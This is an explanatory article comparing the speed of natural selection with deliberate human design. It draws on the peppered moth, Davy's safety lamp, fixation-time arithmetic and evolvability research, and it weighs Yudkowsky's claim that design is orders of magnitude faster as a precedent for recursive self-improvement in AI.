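# Does deliberate design outpace natural selection by orders of magnitude?

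## Natural selection, deliberate design and the claim that compares them

Natural selection and deliberate design both produce complicated things that work, such as the eye and the camera. Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. Deliberate design means making or changing a thing by forming a plan, predicting how it will work and testing it against a goal. Several writers on artificial intelligence, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that design is faster than selection by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They argue that if the arrival of human designers sped things up that much, a machine able to redesign itself might bring another jump of the same kind.

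Whether the comparison holds depends on what selection and design do. Two small cases from the coal-burning England of the early nineteenth century illustrate most of the terms needed to describe them.

### The peppered moth

The peppered moth is normally white, speckled with black. In the early nineteenth century, one moth acquired a mutation, a change in its DNA that its offspring could inherit. Van’t Hof, Campagne and colleagues, in *The industrial melanism mutation in British peppered moths is a transposable element* (2016), traced the mutation to a stretch of DNA that can move from one place in the genome to another. A single copy of it, from either parent, is enough to turn a moth black.

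The team simulated how many generations the DNA around the insertion would have needed to reach its present pattern of variation. Their best estimate for the date of the insertion was 1819. The first recorded sighting of a black moth was in Manchester in 1848, according to Technology Networks' *Jumping gene took peppered moths to the dark side*. The moth has one generation a year, according to *The genome sequence of the peppered moth, Biston betularia Linnaeus, 1758*, so the black form went through about thirty generations before anyone recorded it.

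Meanwhile, soot had darkened the tree bark and pollution had killed the pale lichen on it. Birds hunting by sight now found white moths more easily than black ones, so black moths were more likely to survive and breed. On average, at least half of a black moth's young inherited the new variant and its advantage. Biologists say the black moths had higher fitness, which means only that they left more offspring, on average, in that place at that time. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated the advantage at about a third. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* (2026) cites his figure as unusually strong compared with its own estimate of one or two percent for an insect in a warming climate.

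The air then became cleaner after Britain's Clean Air Acts of the 1950s. The lichen grew back and, as *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* recounts, the pale form recovered. Some biologists had come to doubt that birds had caused any of the changes in the moths, so Michael Majerus, a Cambridge geneticist, spent six years checking. Each night he put one moth into each of twelve netting sleeves around branches in a rural garden. He removed the sleeves before dawn, noted where the moths had settled, and counted any moth missing four hours after sunrise as eaten. Of 4,522 pale moths, 963 disappeared (21%), as did 100 of 342 black ones (29%). Majerus died before publishing. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed his figures and estimated that a black moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91% of a pale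 moth's, with a plausible range of 84 to 97%. Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the missing moths. That birds ate the others is an inference, though a fair one, since these moths rarely fly by day unless disturbed. Among wild moths nearby, the black form fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

People call this process blind because mutations arise whether or not they help, and because selection does not respond to conditions that have not yet arrived. The moth's mutation happened to appear as the trees were darkening, and Parliament's later clean-air laws had no effect on how many offspring black moths left in 1900. But the process is not purely random. In *An Alien God* (2007), Yudkowsky stresses that mutation is random but which mutations spread is not, because a gene's effect on the body correlates with how often that body reproduces.

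### The miner's lamp

In May 1812 an explosion at Felling Colliery in County Durham killed 92 men and boys, according to History Today's *Davy’s lamp described*. Miners needed flames to see by, and the flames ignited firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. A society for preventing such accidents asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. Before any lamp existed, Davy had the goal of making a light that would burn in explosive gas without setting it off.

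Lancaster University's *Davy's work on the lamp* explains that Davy had firedamp sent to London in sealed bottles and experimented on it at the Royal Institution. He found that metal with small enough holes cools a flame that enters them, so the gas on the far side does not catch fire, a principle set out in the Science Museum Group's *Davy Lamps*. Davy could therefore predict, before anyone had carried such a lamp into a mine, that if this metal enclosed the flame, the gas inside might burn but the gas outside would not.

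An early version of Davy's lamp used nested metal cylinders. By the end of December 1815 he had realised that plain wire gauze would do the same job, and he reported that in an explosive mixture the wick went out while the gas burned steadily inside the gauze. On 9 January 1816 John Hodgson, a local clergyman, and some companions took the lamps down Hebburn colliery, and the lamps worked, according to Gresham College's *Safety Underground*. This was ten weeks after Davy first wrote to Hodgson about his ideas for a lamp.

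Davy used foresight, which means choosing a change for its predicted effects before anyone has tried it. His failures happened in London, in small quantities of gas, so nobody had to send a hundred crews down the mines with different lamps and copy whichever lamp came back up. Each variant of a moth, by contrast, is tested by whether it lives or dies. Davy still needed trials, though. Thomas's *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* describes four papers to the Royal Society and a monograph, all full of experiments that Davy and his assistant Michael Faraday carried out between 1815 and 1818.

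### Optimization with and without a goal

Comparing the moth with the lamp requires a description that fits both. Yudkowsky's is the optimization process, which reliably reaches outcomes that would be very improbable if picked at random. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) measures the power of such a process by its ability to steer events into possibilities that are high in some ranking. If we rank all possible strings of DNA by how well the resulting organism would reproduce, nearly all of them are at the bottom, because they build nothing that lives. Natural selection nonetheless produces strings from near the top. If we rank all arrangements of metal, oil and wick by how safely they light a mine, Davy's lamp is one of the similarly rare arrangements near the top.

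However, Davy had his ranking in mind before he began, and it guided what he tried. For the moths, a biologist draws up the ranking afterwards by counting offspring. Selection has no goal, and saying that it "favours" black wings is shorthand for a chain of causes involving soot, birds and eggs.

It is easy to forget that nothing coordinates natural selection across species, and forgetting it leads to bad predictions. Foxes have bodies well built for catching rabbits, and rabbits have bodies well built for getting away. Yudkowsky points out in *An Alien God* that no engineer would give a toaster one part to carry electricity to the coils and another to stop it getting there. Foxes and rabbits conflict in this way because fox genes spread among foxes and rabbit genes among rabbits, with nothing overseeing both. For the same reason, Yudkowsky often writes "evolutions" in the plural.

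### The claim and where it comes from

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which Yudkowsky posted on 3 November 2007, states the claim most plainly. Yudkowsky writes that selection takes some millions of years to produce a new complex adaptation, with several genes that depend on one another, while a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Taken literally, that is a ratio of several billion to one. The figure for selection comes from population-genetics arithmetic that is part of the case for foresight. The programmer's afternoon is an illustration, and Yudkowsky admits in the post that he can't fully explain how people do it.

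Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had earlier made a far more modest claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people can solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection" because they can test what-ifs in their heads, whereas selection has to try them out in the world. He gave no derivation for the figure. It is about a million times smaller than Yudkowsky's, which suggests that the two had different tasks in mind or that neither meant his number as a measurement.

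Both writers cared about the comparison because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The current term for the mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. Yudkowsky defines this broadly to include a system that rewrites its own code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more computers.

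This differs from ordinary progress because it is recursive. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to make further gains, but they could not use them to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI might be able to make comparable changes to itself, though it might also get nowhere. *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) quotes Yudkowsky on EURISKO, an early AI program that modified some of its own rules of thumb. The new rules worked better and produced a few more improvements, but then the process stalled.

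Yudkowsky discussed this at length in late 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about how abruptly a single AI could pull ahead of everyone else, and a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the posts. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008 as arguing that a process good at improving other processes will, once applied to itself, either stall or improve explosively, and is very unlikely to proceed at anything like a human pace. The 2013 report reframed the matter as an open problem in economics about how much further improvement a given improvement in thinking produces.

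These arguments use the gap between natural selection and human design as a precedent. Vinge does so explicitly, expecting a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The 2013 report includes the gap in its definitions, distinguishing human engineering from natural selection partly as "faster and more computationally efficient". Defining engineering this way doesn't show that it is faster or more efficient, or by how much. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can reason abstractly about whole classes of designs, which he presents as a hypothesis.

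### Limits of selection and the creationist argument

Describing selection as slow and blind can sound like arguing that it could not have produced living things. Creationists do argue this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they dispute, among other things, the claim that random variation and a struggle for existence are enough to produce well-adapted organisms. In *The Wonder of Evolution*, posted the day before *Evolutions Are Stupid*, Yudkowsky reports that listeners regularly raise this point, and he answers it.

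Interdependent parts need not arrive together. Suppose gene A is slightly useful alone and spreads until every member of the population has it. Gene B, which is useful only with A, can then spread too. Then a modified A appears that works better but needs B. Removing either gene now breaks the system, and someone who sees only the finished product may conclude that it must have appeared all at once. Yudkowsky's example is the cell, in which DNA stores the instructions and proteins do most of the chemistry, and each seems pointless without the other. RNA, a related molecule, can do both jobs, though badly, and almost certainly came first.

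So a slow process with no foresight can build intricate things, given time, and its slowness helps to explain what biologists find. An appeal to a designer also leaves the designer unexplained. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even if other beings designed aliens, and others designed those beings, the chain almost certainly starts with natural selection. The claim about speed is that the human brain, which natural selection produced, works faster than selection does.

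### Four accounts of the difference

Yudkowsky attributes the speed of design to foresight. Designers pick changes by their predicted effects and can alter several parts at once to suit a plan. Another view holds that lineages have evolved an ability to vary in useful ways, which gives selection better material than random tinkering would and makes it faster than the simple arithmetic implies. A third view attributes designers' speed mainly to techniques that generations have built up by copying and improving what others did. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further and described invention itself as blind trial, in which people make guesses without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do.

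Readers raised some of these points as soon as the 2007 post went up. One replied that rational thought outperforms evolution only when it has a knowledge base to work from. Another pointed out that making random changes and keeping the good ones is a sensible design method if each test takes little enough effort. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a later forum essay, argues that even Einstein was lucky to work at a time when earlier discoveries were already in place.

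These accounts can all be partly true, as the lamp shows. Davy used foresight when he predicted that gauze would hold back a flame, but he tried nested cylinders before he got to gauze, and he invented neither wire gauze nor the chemistry of gases. William Reid Clanny, an Irish doctor, had already described a clumsy safety lamp in 1813, and George Stephenson, then a colliery engineer, demonstrated one of his own in October 1815. When several people develop the same device within three years, their shared knowledge probably helped. The moth's black wings came from a mobile piece of DNA rather than a one-letter copying error, so even there the supply of variation had some structure, whether or not that structure evolved because it was useful.

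The main disagreement is over how much each factor contributes to the gap between design and natural selection, and this matters for the forecast. If foresight accounts for most of the gap, a machine with much better foresight could open another one largely by itself. If most of the gap comes from accumulated knowledge or from trials that take few resources, such a machine would still have to wait for real-world results, as Davy waited for his bottles of gas.

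## The view that foresight makes design faster by orders of magnitude

Yudkowsky's case for foresight begins with a calculation of how slow selection is. He argues in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that nobody understands the human brain well enough to calculate its efficiency, but that selection is simple enough to quantify with population genetics. He uses one formula from that field for the time a useful gene variant needs to spread, and another for its chance of spreading at all. He then considers variants that are useful only in combination, and compares the result with what a programmer can do in an afternoon.

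### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Suppose carriers of a new variant leave 1.03 times as many offspring as everyone else. Biologists call this fractional advantage the selection coefficient, s, so here s is 0.03. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.03. In a population of N individuals the variant starts in one of them, and the ratio is about 1 to N. Just before fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries the variant, a single non-carrier remains and the ratio is about N to 1. In between, the ratio has grown by a factor of N × N. Growth at a small rate s multiplies a quantity by e (about 2.718) every 1/s generations, so the whole journey takes

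generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. Making the population five times larger adds only 107 generations, because the growth compounds. The size of the advantage matters much more. Yudkowsky takes a million as the human population in hunter-gatherer times, and a variant worth 1% would need 2,763 generations to spread through it, or nearly 70,000 years at twenty-five years to a generation. An advantage as large as the one-third that Haldane estimated for black moths would carry a variant through 100,000 individuals in fewer than a hundred generations, but Yudkowsky regards even 3% as large for a mutation.

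The formula treats the spread as smooth, but chance makes it uneven when there are only a few carriers or a few non-carriers. Charlesworth's *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) corrects for chance at both stages and finds that the time can vary substantially, even in very large populations. The time depends surprisingly little on whether one copy of the variant gives the full benefit or an individual needs two. Yudkowsky presents his figures as averages and told a commenter he would be very surprised to see a spread ten times faster or slower.

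Yudkowsky argues that natural selection is slow because a gene can spread only through its own replication. In a market, by contrast, investors notice a profitable business and competitors copy it. He asks readers to imagine Henry Ford building one car, selling it, buying parts for 1.01 cars, and repeating the process until he had a million.

### The chance of spreading at all

A new variant begins in one individual, which may die before it breeds. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth 2022) traces the mathematics of this risk to the statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher assumed that the number of surviving offspring follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are many independent chances, each small. If carriers average m = 1 + s surviving offspring, where s is the variant's advantage, the chance that a particular carrier leaves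 none is e^(−m). For s = 0.03, about 36% of such variants vanish in one generation, and the offspring of the survivors then run the same risk.

Haldane took the calculation to its end. Let x be the chance that the variant's whole line eventually dies out. This happens only if the line of every one of the first carrier's offspring dies out, which for Poisson numbers means x = e^(m(x−1)). Now write p for the chance of survival, 1 − x, and expand the exponential for small p. The equation reduces to sp ≈ p²/2, and so

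probability of fixation ≈ 2s

A variant with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading through the population. Charlesworth notes that a variant with a 10% advantage still disappears about 80% of the time. Population size doesn't affect these odds because the variant survives or disappears by chance while few individuals carry it. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, in which 2s is divided by the variance in offspring number. Good variants therefore disappear even more often in a species where a few parents produce most of the young.

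The same mutation can happen again, but it may take a while. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, so in a population of a million, a particular error occurs about once every hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, it would take about seventeen occurrences on average, or some 1,700 generations, to get one that does. Spreading would then take another 921 generations, so for a single specified mutation in a population of this size, the wait is longer than the spread.

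### One part after another

Yudkowsky uses the sequence of gene A, then B, then a modified A to estimate how long a complex adaptation takes to evolve. He points out that the other genes in a population are part of each gene's environment, so B helps only where A is reliably present, just as thick fur helps only where cold weather is reliable.

In Yudkowsky's example, B gives a 5% advantage alongside A and none without it. While 1% of the population carries A, B occurs alongside A only one time in a hundred. Its average advantage is then 0.05% and its chance of fixation 0.1%, compared with 10% once everyone has A. Almost every early copy of B will therefore die out, so he allows about a thousand generations for A, another thousand for B, another thousand for the improved A and so on, and arrives at several million years. He doesn't say how many steps he assumes. A hundred steps would take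 2.5 million years in a species with twenty-five-year generations, but 100,000 years in a moth that breeds annually.

Yudkowsky argues in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that species can't copy each other's inventions. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions gain nothing. A reader of the essay raised one exception, horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms that are not parent and offspring. The reader thought it trivial in mammals. Yudkowsky's rule holds up well for foxes and snakes but is much weaker for bacteria, which often acquire antibiotic resistance from other species through horizontal transfer. Even in bacteria, an acquired gene still has to spread through its new population as its carriers leave more descendants.

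### What the programmer does differently

Yudkowsky contrasts this with his example of a programmer who produces a hundred parts in an afternoon. He credits human designers with five abilities, each of which removes one of the delays just described. A programmer adding an "undo" command to a drawing program can illustrate these abilities.

A programmer can write one part of a program because another part will need it later. For example, an undo feature needs a record of the user's actions, which is useless until she writes the code that reads it. A gene with no present use doesn't help its carriers have more offspring, so natural selection doesn't favor it, however valuable it might become later.

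She can change several parts together. If the record needs a new format, she alters the code that writes it and the code that reads it before she runs either. A doesn't have to become common before B appears, because she introduces both at once.

A designer can learn from a single test. If pressing undo in a drawing program erases the whole picture, she knows something is wrong. By contrast, a 3% advantage in number of offspring can't be detected in one life or even ten, and chance events in individual lives eliminate 94% of the variants that have it.

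The programmer can use the missing picture to trace the fault to the few lines that run when someone presses undo. She can think about what sort of mistake would cause this, while leaving the rest of the program alone. By contrast, when an animal dies young, its good genes are lost along with its bad ones.

And she can decide which changes are worth trying. A population has to wait for the right mutation to happen.

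Yudkowsky says people design by "goal-directed backward chaining using combinatorial modular representations". Roughly, they start from the result they want, work back through the steps that would produce it, and think in units they can recombine. He adds that nobody could build a mind from this description. The argument for foresight is therefore much more precise about selection's handicaps than about how designers avoid them.

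Yudkowsky also mentions that the programmer can post her code on the internet. That is a large advantage over snakes, but it comes from copying, which doesn't require foresight, so a comparison that includes it can't credit the whole gap to foresight. His further suggestion that some designs, such as freely rotating wheels, are nearly impossible for selection to produce is a separate claim from the one about speed.

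### Many variants at once

The 768 generations are a delay, and a process with a long delay can still have a high output, just as letters from Australia can arrive every day even if each one takes a week.

In *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, Stephan (2025) uses earlier estimates for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* of a population of five million and an average advantage of 0.2%. These imply that a successful variant needs about 20,000 generations to spread. In that time, about twenty other strongly selected variants could start to spread on the same chromosome. The chromosome could therefore complete a change roughly every thousand generations, although each change takes about 20,000.

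If two useful mutations arise in different individuals, their descendants compete, and one mutation may drive out the other. Sex reduces this interference through recombination, the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm, which can put both mutations on one chromosome. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) calculates that the remaining interference limits selection to spreading about one variant per centimorgan through the whole population every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome in which an exchange occurs about 1% of the time. At that limit, a genome of 1,000 centimorgans could complete the spread of five variants per generation. In the paper's simulations, the rate could rise somewhat above the limit, but only slowly. The model favors selection by assuming that helpful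 mutations never run out, and the number of bits of information that selection can gain per generation may impose a tighter limit.

Selection has also acted on many parts of human DNA. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, compared 7,244 ancient and present-day individuals from five regions of the world and found 31 statistically strong signals of selection. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, describe directional selection as widespread in that region. The 31 signals come from different populations, and a variant under selection may never spread to the whole population, but a species doesn't have to finish one improvement before it begins the next.

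This makes selection much more productive at small, separate improvements than you would expect from the figure of 768 generations. But it doesn't shorten a chain in which every part depends on the one before, so Yudkowsky's case depends more on the argument about sequence than on the fixation time.

### Recombination and existing variation

Yudkowsky's figure of a thousand generations per step assumes that A reaches everyone before B starts to spread. In the comments, he agreed that there would be significant pressure for B once half the population carried A, though he didn't know offhand how long that would take. It takes half the total time, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow by a factor of N instead of N × N. In the example with s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, A passes 1% at about generation 230 and 50% at generation 384, while B's average advantage climbs from 0.05%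 to 2.5%. If each part starts to spread once half the population carries the previous one, the chain takes about half as long, which is a small correction to a ratio of billions.

Recombination allows a similar time saving. Stephan considers two mutations, with selective advantages of 10% and 20%, in a population of 20,000. They would take about 300 generations to reach fixation one after the other, but fewer than 198 if they overlap and recombination joins them. Each of these mutations is useful alone, however, so the example doesn't test the case in which B is useful only with A.

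Variation already present in a population saves more time. When conditions change, a variant that used to make no difference may become useful when thousands of individuals already carry it. *Mutation, drift and selection in single-driver hematologic malignancy*, a study of mutant blood cells that outgrow normal ones, uses a version of the fixation formula, (2 ln N − ln i)/s, for a variant that starts with i copies. In a population of a million, a variant with a 3% advantage takes 614 generations to spread to everyone if 1% of individuals already carry it, compared with 921 if it starts from a single copy. There is also no need to wait some 1,700 generations for a mutation that escapes chance loss, since a variant with 10,000 carriers is very unlikely to disappear. The total falls from about 2,600 generations to about 600.

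Existing variation might remove the need for each part to be useful when it first appears. In *Cryptic Genetic Variation Can Make Irreducible Complexity a Common Mode of Adaptation* (2013), Trotter, Weissman and colleagues modelled the hardest case, in which several mutations are harmful individually and helpful only together. In a large asexual population, an individual with the full set can appear while the separate mutations are still rare. Sex makes this harder because the rare individual with the full set will probably mate with one that lacks it, and recombination then breaks up the set in their offspring.

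In the model, populations get around this through cryptic variation, meaning mutations that have little effect in normal conditions. Selection hardly removes them, so they can become fairly common. When the environment changes, the stress exposes their effects, and some individuals turn out to carry a useful set. Trotter and colleagues simulated this for sets of up to four mutations. Any particular set seldom spread, but they estimate that a population of a million, with a mutation rate plausible for fruit flies, holds about a hundred million potential sets of four. When the mutations were well hidden and in large enough supply, more than half of the expected adaptations involved two or more mutations.

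That result depends on the model's assumption that a random set of four parts is roughly as likely to be useful as a set of two. The team acknowledges that the conclusion might fail if each extra part cut the chance by many orders of magnitude. For a mechanism with a hundred parts, such a drop seems very likely, since nearly all random collections of a hundred mutations would do nothing useful together. Cryptic variation is a good reason to doubt that small sets of parts must evolve one at a time, but it helps selection much less with anything as intricate as what the programmer produced in an afternoon.

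### "Order created per unit time"

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky applied the contrast to the whole history of the Earth. He wrote that a programmer creates "complex order" vastly faster than selection within a species does, and that selection creates it vastly faster than anything on Earth did before life. A graph of "order created per unit time" would therefore show two discontinuities, one when life began and one when human designers arrived. He listed this among several observations about growth, some of which describe much smoother curves. In computer chess, for example, exponentially more computing power only steadily increases how many moves ahead a program can search. He warned against picking any one of these curves as the model for AI.

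Yudkowsky didn't draw the graph, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because complex order has no unit. He concedes that the report's own measure of optimization power "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". Counting parts is no easier. The 2007 text puts a programmer's output at a hundred parts in an afternoon, the 2013 text puts it at hundreds in a day or an hour, and neither explains how many genes are equivalent to one part of a program. The gap between design and natural selection could vary greatly with the unit chosen.

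The two times also cover different stages. The 768 generations start once the mutation exists and end when every member of the population has it, while the programmer's afternoon ends when the design exists on one computer. This difference is partly justified, because in selection the spreading is also the test and helps make the next part possible. But a fair comparison would include the time it takes other people to try her code and adopt it, which is often months or years.

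Yudkowsky also compares one programmer with one species, whereas a graph for the whole Earth would have to add up millions of species, each with many variants spreading at once. That would raise the line for selection long before humans appeared. A gap of several billion to one could still leave a jump after large corrections, but its size depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

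## The view that evolved organisms vary in better than random ways

Yudkowsky's arithmetic describes what happens to a useful mutation once it exists, but not how often a random change in DNA produces something useful, which depends on the organism. A mutation alters a body by altering how it grows, and some ways of growing turn random changes into workable bodies more often than others do. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. According to Pelabon, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2025), it was in the 1990s that biologists recognized they had to explain this capacity. Some biologists now hold that past selection has shaped the variation that selection works on today. If so, mutations still arise without regard to whether they are useful, but a population can do more with them than the phrase "blind search" suggests.

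### How one mutation can change many parts

Some of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos have thick beaks, and others have thin ones. If the upper beak, lower beak, skull and jaw muscles each needed their own mutations, selection would have to fit them together in many small steps, as in Yudkowsky's chain of gene A, gene B and a modified A. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, argue that far fewer steps may be enough. Their evidence comes from Clifford Tabin's laboratory, which found that embryos of a large-beaked finch produce the signalling protein Bmp earlier and in greater amounts than those of a small-beaked one. When the laboratory added Bmp to the developing face of a chicken embryo, the chick grew a deep, broad beak whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. Raising the level of a second protein, calmodulin, made the beak longer.

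The experiment shows that beak development coordinates the parts by itself, though not how many mutations the finches' evolution actually involved. But many different mutations could have changed the strength of the Bmp signal, because a cell can make more of the protein, break it down more slowly or become more sensitive to it.

In their theory of facilitated variation, Gerhart and Kirschner propose that animals since the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago, have evolved mainly by changing when, where and how much they use an old set of parts. About 79% of mouse genes have counterparts in bacteria, plants, fungi or animals only distantly related to vertebrates. Most changes to the working regions of such genes are lethal, so animals have evolved more by rearranging the parts than by changing the parts themselves.

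Several features of animal development make rearrangement easier. For instance, a simple signal can trigger a complicated response that the cells could already produce. In a vertebrate embryo, certain cells would become nervous tissue if they didn't inhibit one another, and a nearby group of cells triggers this change just by blocking the inhibition. A mutation can therefore move such a signal to another place or time without specifying the response.

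Tissues also adjust to one another as they grow. When a forelimb evolves into a wing, its bones change length and thickness, but the muscles, nerves and blood vessels don't need matching mutations. Muscle cells take up positions relative to the bone and skin, wherever those are. Nerves send out more fibers than they need, and only the fibers that reach a muscle survive. Blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. Because these processes happen with or without the mutation, a mutation that lengthens the bones can still produce a working limb.

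Body plans are modular too. An insect embryo divides into about 100 regions and a vertebrate embryo into perhaps 200, each with its own combination of active control genes. The same kind of bone-forming cell makes ribs in the chest and none in the neck. A mutation can change one region without affecting the others, so it is less likely to kill the animal.

These features are all part of the genotype–phenotype map, the relation between an organism's DNA and its body. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) illustrates it with height. If each leg varies independently, a taller animal needs several mutations, and animals with only some of them may be worse off than their parents. If the legs vary together, one mutation may help at once, even though it is just as random.

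Reuse can also be quick. Williams reports in *Evolutionary Rewiring* that bacteria lacking a protein essential for growing flagella, the tails they swim with, regained their flagella in as little as four days. In each strain, mutations had enabled a distantly related protein to take over the missing one's function.

### Mutation rates that evolve

All organisms proofread and repair their DNA, which keeps mutation rates low. Bacteria sometimes lose part of this machinery, and *Adapting the engine to the fuel* puts their mutation rates at 50 to 100 times normal when this happens. In Yudkowsky's population of a million, the average wait for a particular mutation that escapes chance loss would fall from 1,700 generations to 17 if the mutation rate rose a hundredfold. The mutation would still need 921 generations to spread, and harmful mutations would also become a hundred times more common.

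*Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of twelve *E. coli* populations in a long-running laboratory experiment evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original, but most of these six later evolved lower rates. According to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, researchers still dispute whether selection adjusts mutation rates to suit later evolution.

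Some disease-causing bacteria avoid most of the harm that mutations can cause because only certain genes mutate quickly. These genes affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings, and they contain short repeated sequences that cells often miscopy. Some descendants therefore differ in traits that help them survive the host's immune system, while the rest of their DNA stays stable.

### The objection that selection cannot prepare for the future

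Natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits it hasn't yet produced. In a thesis on the evolution of evolvability, Kounios calls this indisputable and says it has continually frustrated attempts to build a theory. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) write in *How evolution learns to generalise* that where selection can affect how much offspring vary, it nearly always reduces the variation, because reliably producing what works now is better than flexibility.

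Gerhart and Kirschner accept the objection and reply that evolvability is a by-product. Blood vessels that grow towards starved tissue help an animal now, for instance during pregnancy. The same response happens to keep a mutant with longer bones alive. Experiments on single proteins fit this explanation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes one in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new color. The strongly selected variants folded more reliably, so they tolerated more mutations and reached the new color sooner.

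The by-product explanation requires only ordinary selection, but it gives no reason for evolvability to keep improving. Selection could keep improving it if future conditions resembled past ones, and computer simulations can test whether this happens.

### Simulations with changing goals

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved two kinds of simple system. One was an electronic circuit of up to twelve NAND gates, with four inputs (x, y, w and z) and one output. A NAND gate's output is off only when both its inputs are on. Each circuit's genome was a string of 104 bits that specified the wiring, and its fitness was the fraction of the sixteen possible input combinations for which its output was correct. The team ran populations of 5,000 circuits for 100,000 generations. Mutations were random, and fitter circuits left more copies.

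Some populations had the same goal throughout. For example, a circuit might have to switch on if x differs from y or w differs from z. For other populations, the goal changed every 20 generations, but only in one component, so the circuit might now have to switch on if x *equals* y or w differs from z. This change reverses the right answer for half the input combinations but keeps the goal's structure, with one test on x and y, another on w and z, and a rule for combining them.

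The other system was RNA, whose strands fold into shapes that depend on their sequence. The team evolved populations of 500 strands, each 76 letters long in the main example, towards the cloverleaf shape of a natural molecule. In the changing version, the target shape changed one hairpin at a time, with the hairpin opening into a loop or closing again.

Within a few thousand generations, populations with changing goals could often adapt to each switch in a single generation, with one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a switch. The circuits that evolved under changing goals had separate modules for the separate tests, and a few "trigger" positions in the genome where one mutation converted a module from one test to the other.

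That dozenfold advantage was for goals the populations had met before, so it measures memory. To test whether they could generalize, Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers from the two kinds of population and gave them a goal that neither kind had seen. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the changing-goal genomes took over in about 75% of runs with circuits and 68% with RNA, where 50% would mean no advantage. When one part of the goal was new, they took over in about 70% of runs with circuits, but there was no significant difference with RNA. With goals chosen at random, neither kind had an advantage.

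The circuits that evolved under changing goals usually had more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and penalized larger circuits even slightly, the circuits' ability to vary usefully declined within a few tens of generations. When the goals alternated between randomly chosen tasks, populations typically found no good solution that could adapt quickly to both. The benefit therefore depends on an environment that keeps combining the same demands in new ways. Parter and colleagues argue that natural environments are like this, because animals everywhere have to digest food, avoid predators and reproduce. That is plausible, but they chose goals for their simulations that split neatly into parts.

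### The argument that evolution learns

Richard Watson, a computer scientist, and Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist, think such results are examples of a general principle. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), they propose that evolution can use past experience to direct later change, in the same formal sense that a learning system does. Watson, Mills and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015).

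The argument for this view first distinguishes improving an answer from improving a model that produces answers. A neural network's model consists of the strengths of the connections between its units. Training can be as crude as changing the strength of one connection slightly at random and keeping the change if the output improves. Mutation and selection do the same thing to whatever they act on.

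Genes also form a network, because the activity of one raises or lowers the activity of others. Biologists generally model each gene's activity as a weighted sum of its inputs, passed through a curve, which is also how a simple neural network works. Mutations can strengthen or weaken the link between two genes. Suppose natural selection repeatedly favors animals that have both long forelegs and long hind legs. A mutation that links the two traits helps immediately, because it produces the combination more reliably. Over many generations, links build up between traits that were useful together, and few form between traits that were useful separately.

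The network then records which traits go together. It can reproduce combinations that worked before and produce new ones with the same underlying structure, as a trained neural network can classify a picture it has never seen. This answers the objection about the future, because every link spread for its immediate benefit. A neural network has no access to its future test cases either, and it does well on them only if they resemble its training data.

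Kouvaris and colleagues used this analogy to predict when evolution would generalize. They simulated gene networks that built insect-like bodies from four features, such as front wings or a tail, and defined a family of eight target bodies. The populations experienced only three of them. When the target changed very quickly, the populations evolved one compromise body that matched none of the three, and when it changed very slowly, they became stuck on the first. At intermediate speeds, they could produce all three and, less often, three others they had not experienced.

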